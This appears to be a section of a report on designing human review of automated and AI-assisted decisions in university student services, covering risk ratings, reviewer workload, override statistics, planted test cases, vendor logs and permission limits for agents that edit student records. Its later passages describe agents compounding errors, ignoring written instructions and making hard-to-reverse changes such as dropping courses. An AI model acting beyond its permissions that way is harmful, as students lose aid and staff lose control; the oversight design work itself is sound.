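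Symplicity's *What’s next in Access after the APAC Accessibility Innovation Forum* reports that disability staff at a September 2025 meeting in Melbourne asked for smarter automation of renewals and approvals, but not for the removal of oversight. This suggests that the company's customers want modest changes. Symplicity has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what Glasgow is planning.

### Following up the students who never met an adviser

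US and British law both support having a person decide refusals and any accommodation that affects what a course tests. The case for allowing approval without human review is persuasive for renewals and a short list of cheap, common accommodations, because waiting for those does real harm and a mistaken approval usually does little. AI summaries of medical documents, and any model that recommends accommodations, should be shown to work before they are used, since no published study seems to have tested either in a disability office.

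Glasgow intends to review its new model four to six months after it starts. A university planning such a review could learn a good deal by randomly dividing the students whose requests are all on the list into two groups. Half would get automatic approval, and half would get the same accommodations plus an appointment. Halfway through the term, a specialist who didn't know which group each student was in would ask them about remaining barriers. About 300 students in each group would be enough to detect a rise in unmet needs from 20% to 30%.

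AI summaries need a separate test with invented files. Some coordinators would prepare for a meeting by reading the original documents, and others by reading an AI summary. An actor playing Marcus would mention the laboratory only if asked. Researchers would then count how many coordinators in each group found out that he couldn't hold the glassware.

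## How to build a review that can change the outcome

Reviewers have done best when they had their own evidence, time to look at it and the power to act on it. A university has to arrange all three in advance, mostly by paying for staff time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that common assumptions about human overseers are too optimistic.

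### Listing the steps and rating the harm

Building the review starts with a list of every step at which software changes what happens to a student. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated if software gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences her, or takes one decision in a series leading to the final one. By that test, the list should include the summary of Marcus's medical letter and a rule that closes a case after two weeks without a reply. Front-line staff should help write the list, because purchasing records won't show that a coordinator has been pasting letters into a chatbot.

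For each step, the university then rates how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Canadian departments do this with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and converts the total into one of four levels. Before a June 2025 amendment, recorded in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let software decide alone at the two lower levels and required a person to make the final decision at the two higher ones.

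A university should use the tool's questions without adding the scores into a single total. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 31%. That would put it at the second level, where software could decide alone. Real systems would score points elsewhere, but a low score for simple data can still offset a high score for severe harm. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. It would be safer to let the worst plausible harm determine the oversight arrangement, and to treat "don't know" as a reason for caution.

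Rating risk by whole field is also too coarse. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches lower risks to monitoring and higher risks to a person's involvement in each decision, and gives financial fraud detection as a case for monitoring. That may suit a bank that texts a customer about an odd payment, but a fraud flag on a FAFSA can cost a student a year's aid.

A finished list might include these entries:

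| Step | Worst likely error | Can staff undo it? | Arrangement | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers a question about a grant deadline | The student misses the grant | Only if the university pays | Vetted answers; a person reads the log | Duty aid officer, same working day |
| Software summarises an income appeal | The summary omits a decisive fact | Yes, before the award | An officer reads the original first | The officer who signs, before rent is due |
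| A score sets the advisers' call list | A struggling student gets no call | Partly, later in term | Advisers also call some students not on the list | Head of advising, weekly |
| A filter looks for danger in messages | Nobody responds that night | No | Immediate alert and crisis number | On-call clinician, within minutes |
| Software approves extra examination time | Another need goes unnoticed | Mostly | Automatic approval, then follow-up | Disability coordinator, third week of term |

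The deadline should depend on when the harm occurs. If Luis's rent is due on the first of the month and a payment takes three working days to arrive, an officer who decides on the 30th has decided too late. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding organisations accountable for their language-model applications, describes escalation routes in terms of a trigger, a named party and a response time. The named person needs a deputy, and the office needs a rule for cases that nobody decides in time. If the case concerns an accommodation, the student could have provisional support until someone decides.

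### 3,000 flagged cases and four reviewers

Suppose software flags 3,000 cases, and four reviewers have six hours a day for five days to review them. That is 7,200 minutes, or 2.4 minutes a case. If a real check takes 20 minutes, they can review 360 cases, or 12%. The other 2,640 wait or go through unread.

A quick look at everything first doesn't help much. One minute per case would leave time for 210 full checks, and two minutes would leave time for only 60. The office has four better remedies, each with a different drawback:

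| Remedy | What it takes here | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | A threshold high enough to flag 360 cases | Students who needed the flag, or the fund that pays undetected fraud |
| More staff | 34 reviewers for the week | The university |
| Slower automation | 42 working days with the same four reviewers | Students waiting for a result |
| No adverse action until review | 2,640 students keep their money or place for now | The university or fund, if some were not entitled |

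Whether to cut the number of flags depends on what a flag does. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 flags are correct, and 180 of those are among the 360 highest scores. Raising the threshold to flag only those 360 students reduces wrong flags from 2,400 to 180 but misses 420 real cases. That may be worthwhile if a flag freezes a student's aid, but if it prompts a call from an adviser, 420 students lose help they needed.

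Adding staff is the direct solution, but 30 temporary reviewers would lack the experience that helps people notice errors. Slowing the software works for a single batch, but if 3,000 flags arrive every week, the backlog grows by 2,640 a week, so the office would have to limit the software to about 72 flags a day.

Holding off adverse action protects students best when money is at stake and the university can recover a mistaken payment. But leaving payments in place can cost more than checking them. Checking the remaining 2,640 cases would take 880 hours, or about $35,000 at $40 an hour. If each student receives $1,000 and the university recovers nothing, the mistaken payments would exceed that cost once more than about 1.3% of the students are not entitled to the money. Colleges can't always pay first, since they must confirm a student's identity before paying aid on a FAFSA that the federal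 fraud screen rejected. In counselling, waiting for a review can harm the student, so the default should be to contact them.

Faster checks can also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models AI-assisted work and draws attention to rare errors that take a long time to put right. When cases arrive at random and one person handles them,

average wait = *a* × (average of squared handling times) ÷ 2(1 − *a* × average handling time),

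where *a* is the number of cases arriving per minute. With one case every 25 minutes and a fixed handling time of 20 minutes, students wait 40 minutes on average. Now let software halve the handling time for 95% of cases, while the other 5% contain an error that takes 150 minutes to sort out. The average handling time falls to 17 minutes, but the average wait rises to 76. An office that measured only time per case would report an improvement.

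Any of these plans can fail if managers later fill the reviewers' hours with other work. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at a 2025 workshop saw a conflict between meaningful oversight and institutions' wish to cut costs. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes limiting the workload for each shift and giving staff no other tasks during oversight work. A four-person aid office would struggle to keep reviewers free of other tasks in August, but it could reserve two mornings a week for reviews.

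### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, so that a score doesn't shape their view. Luis's officer would only need to write a one-line note on which income to use, and this might take two minutes. The method works less well in a queue of flagged cases, because the officer already knows that the software has flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged files would help.

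The office needs to check a random sample of unflagged files to find cases the software missed. *Queue & AI* adds that people who want to cheat can learn where a fixed threshold lies and stay just below it. Random checks make that riskier. Most checks will find nothing. If one in 100 unflagged files contains a missed case, finding one takes about 33 hours of reading on average. Staff should start with the files they already have, so that honest students don't have to prove anything.

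Giving reviewers the original evidence protects students when a summary omits the decisive sentence. Reading it takes most of the 20 minutes, and more staff see medical letters. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need. An aid office would have to do this carefully, because a filter that hid everything about health in Dana's letter would probably also hide her remark about feeling hopeless.

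Planted test cases are useful outside a trial too, because they keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Their main drawback is the staff time needed to prepare them and remove them afterwards. The EDPS supports such tests only when they don't affect anyone's case or hinder the reviewers. Staff should know that the office plants cases, though not when, or they may feel that their managers are trying to trap them.

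Override records can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, such as one campus producing most of the corrections. They are easy to keep, but staff will override less if managers treat each override as lost time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore holds that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. Requiring written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software also discourages overrides. Asking for two sentences whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees avoids this problem and adds perhaps three minutes to every case.

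An appeal should go to someone new, since the original reviewer has a decision to defend. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would check that a different person actually re-examines the case and would test whether people can use the procedure. A small office may have nobody else qualified, so it might need an agreement with another department or a neighbouring university. The new reviewer should also decide before seeing the software's output, which could lead her to repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

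Students need a person they can reach before a problem becomes an appeal. A named officer with a phone number and fixed hours can correct a wrong address or a misread form in one call. The office must staff those hours even when no one calls. Managers can test this by having a student employee call the number each month and note how long it takes to reach someone who can change a decision.

Finally, the office needs a rule for when to switch the tool off, written before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, staff may keep using a faulty tool because nobody knows how many errors justify stopping it. The rule might be to stop after six or more errors in a random check of 100 cases. A tool with a usual error rate of 2% would fail that check by chance less than 2% of the time, while one whose error rate had risen to 10% would fail about 94% of the time. For a crisis filter, a single missed emergency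 might be enough to start an immediate review. EDPS wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. To be able to stop the tool, the office also has to keep a manual procedure and staff who know how to use it.

These safeguards use the same hours as the review. The figures below are assumptions for an office that applies them to every case:

| Work | Minutes per case |
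|---|---|
| Check against the original evidence | 20 |
| First judgement | 2 |
| Written reasons | 3 |
| One planted case for every 20 real ones, at 25 minutes | 1.25 |
| One unflagged case for every 20 flagged ones, at 25 minutes | 1.25 |
| Appeals in one case out of 20, at 40 minutes | 2 |
| Total | 29.5 |

The four reviewers can now handle 244 cases a week, or 8% of the 3,000, instead of 360. EDPS also suggests that two people independently review high-impact decisions, which would roughly double the time spent on the main items. Few offices could do all of this for reminders and routine approvals, so they should reserve the full set for decisions where an error would be serious and hard to undo.

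### Why an override rate says little about quality

Many offices will count overrides because their software does it for them. Using the symbols from the earlier calculation, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct results she changes by mistake,

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

One number cannot determine three unknowns. In each of the invented offices below, reviewers overrode 20 of 1,000 results:

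| | Software's errors | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 18 | 2 | 184 |
| Accurate software, poor judgement | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A high rate of intervention is also ambiguous, because the software may be bad or the reviewer may distrust good advice. EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed, but a university would first have to establish that the interventions were right.

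*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, but this holds only over many cases. If software is wrong 1% of the time, a batch of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a careful reviewer would then have nothing to correct.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person has to distinguish signs of trouble from everything else. Her performance depends on how many real problems she catches and how often she sees one that isn't there. Planted errors can be used to measure her catch rate. If the attentive reviewer in the table caught 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from about 68% to 99%. The inattentive reviewer would probably catch about two, so 20 cases would be enough to tell them apart, as long as the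 planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

Another specialist should also re-examine a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, without seeing either conclusion. In a sample of 100 from each office, she would typically find about 19 errors in the second office and none in the first. Re-examining the overrides in the same way would show that all 20 in the third office were wrong. When careful officers could reasonably differ, as over Luis's income, the specialist should ask whether the award was defensible, because a different amount isn't necessarily an error.

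Time spent and confidence are poor substitutes for these tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They tested the code and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An aid officer could likewise spend 20 minutes rereading a summary without opening the letter it summarizes.

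### What oversight is like as a job

Two small studies suggest why attention fades even when a review looks well designed. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read and gave feedback on at least five of its anonymised conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

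The tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive, and most did not know whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers used it to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine. The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that the people responsible for the course have to decide how the assistant should behave, because they cannot settle that question through screen design.

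In week nine, the researchers also gave the tutors new tools, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with colleagues. The tutors liked both, and nearly all then rated their sense of mastery higher. But they valued the filter partly because it let them pick the most interesting conversations, and a dull one may well contain a wrong answer about a deadline. An office could let staff choose half of the conversations they read and assign the rest at random.

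Faas and colleagues found a similar preference for pleasant work in their 2025 grading workshops. Twelve experienced graders checked the AI's marks. In four groups, they then discussed what had helped or hindered them and designed a better screen on paper. Two groups removed the "accept" button for individual tests to discourage people from regrading every answer. That might suit a check of the whole system, but a student whose grant is at stake needs someone to decide her case.

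One grader looked for marks that were too high and felt bad about lowering them. Another in the same group looked for students who had failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. If reviewers in student services feel the same way, they may correct harsh errors more readily than generous ones. A university might accept that for extra examination time but be less willing to accept it for a hardship fund with a fixed budget.

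Neither study measured how many of the AI's errors people caught, so better morale may not mean better review. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new tools, and the graders spent 20 minutes on the task. Both groups worked on coursework, where a mistake usually does less harm than one about money or care. Their complaints still suggest some simple improvements, such as showing reviewers what happened to their corrections and holding a monthly meeting to settle disputed cases.

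### Contracts, and agents that change records

A university can't run most of these checks on software it buys unless the contract allows it. Before its 2025 amendment, the Canadian directive required departments to obtain every released version of proprietary components and to keep the right to test them and to let outsiders audit them. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model may be unable to hand over the model, but it can still name the version in use, provide a test copy of the service and keep logs.

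The logs should record the student's question or data, the sources the software looked up, the software's version and output, and any changes staff made. They should include conversations that never reached staff, so that if the chatbot gives a wrong grant deadline, the university can find everyone who received the same answer. Few people should have access to logs that identify students, because students may have written about their health, but the university needs some way to identify a student from the logs to correct her award.

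Notice of changes matters because an update can make earlier tests worthless. EDPS wants organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever a system changes, since staff may have trained on errors the new version no longer makes. A university might ask for 30 days' notice and rerun a fixed set of old cases before accepting the update. It should also ask how much human review a product needs, because products with similar accuracy can need different amounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases at 20 minutes each, the difference would be 320 hours of review.

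Agents need firmer limits because they act before anyone reads what they have done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent can store an error and reuse it, that one error can cause several others, and that restoring a record may not reverse the effects outside it. If an agent wrongly drops a student's course, she may fall below full-time status, and another system may cut her grant. Putting the course back on her record the next morning doesn't restore the grant or free the place another student has taken. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, but dropping a course and cutting a grant could take fewer than ten.

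Published rules for agents that write to student records are hard to find, so a university will probably have to set its own. It could let an agent read the records a task requires, draft messages, and make changes that staff can fully undo, such as booking an appointment. A named person would have to approve anything that drops a course, changes bank details, reduces aid, refuses an accommodation or closes a welfare case. If reviewers lack the time to judge such requests, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would confine the software to actions within preset limits rather than leave the requests in an approval queue. For a university, that should mean removing the agent's permission to take those actions.

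The agent's limits should be set in its access rights, since a language model may not follow a written instruction. The agent should also have its own account, so that staff can tell its changes from a colleague's and block it without locking anyone else out. A cap on the number of changes limits the damage from faults that nobody notices right away. An agent that makes 200 changes an hour could alter 2,800 records between six in the evening and eight the next morning. If it had to stop after 50 changes until someone checked a sample, the office would have at most 50 students to call.
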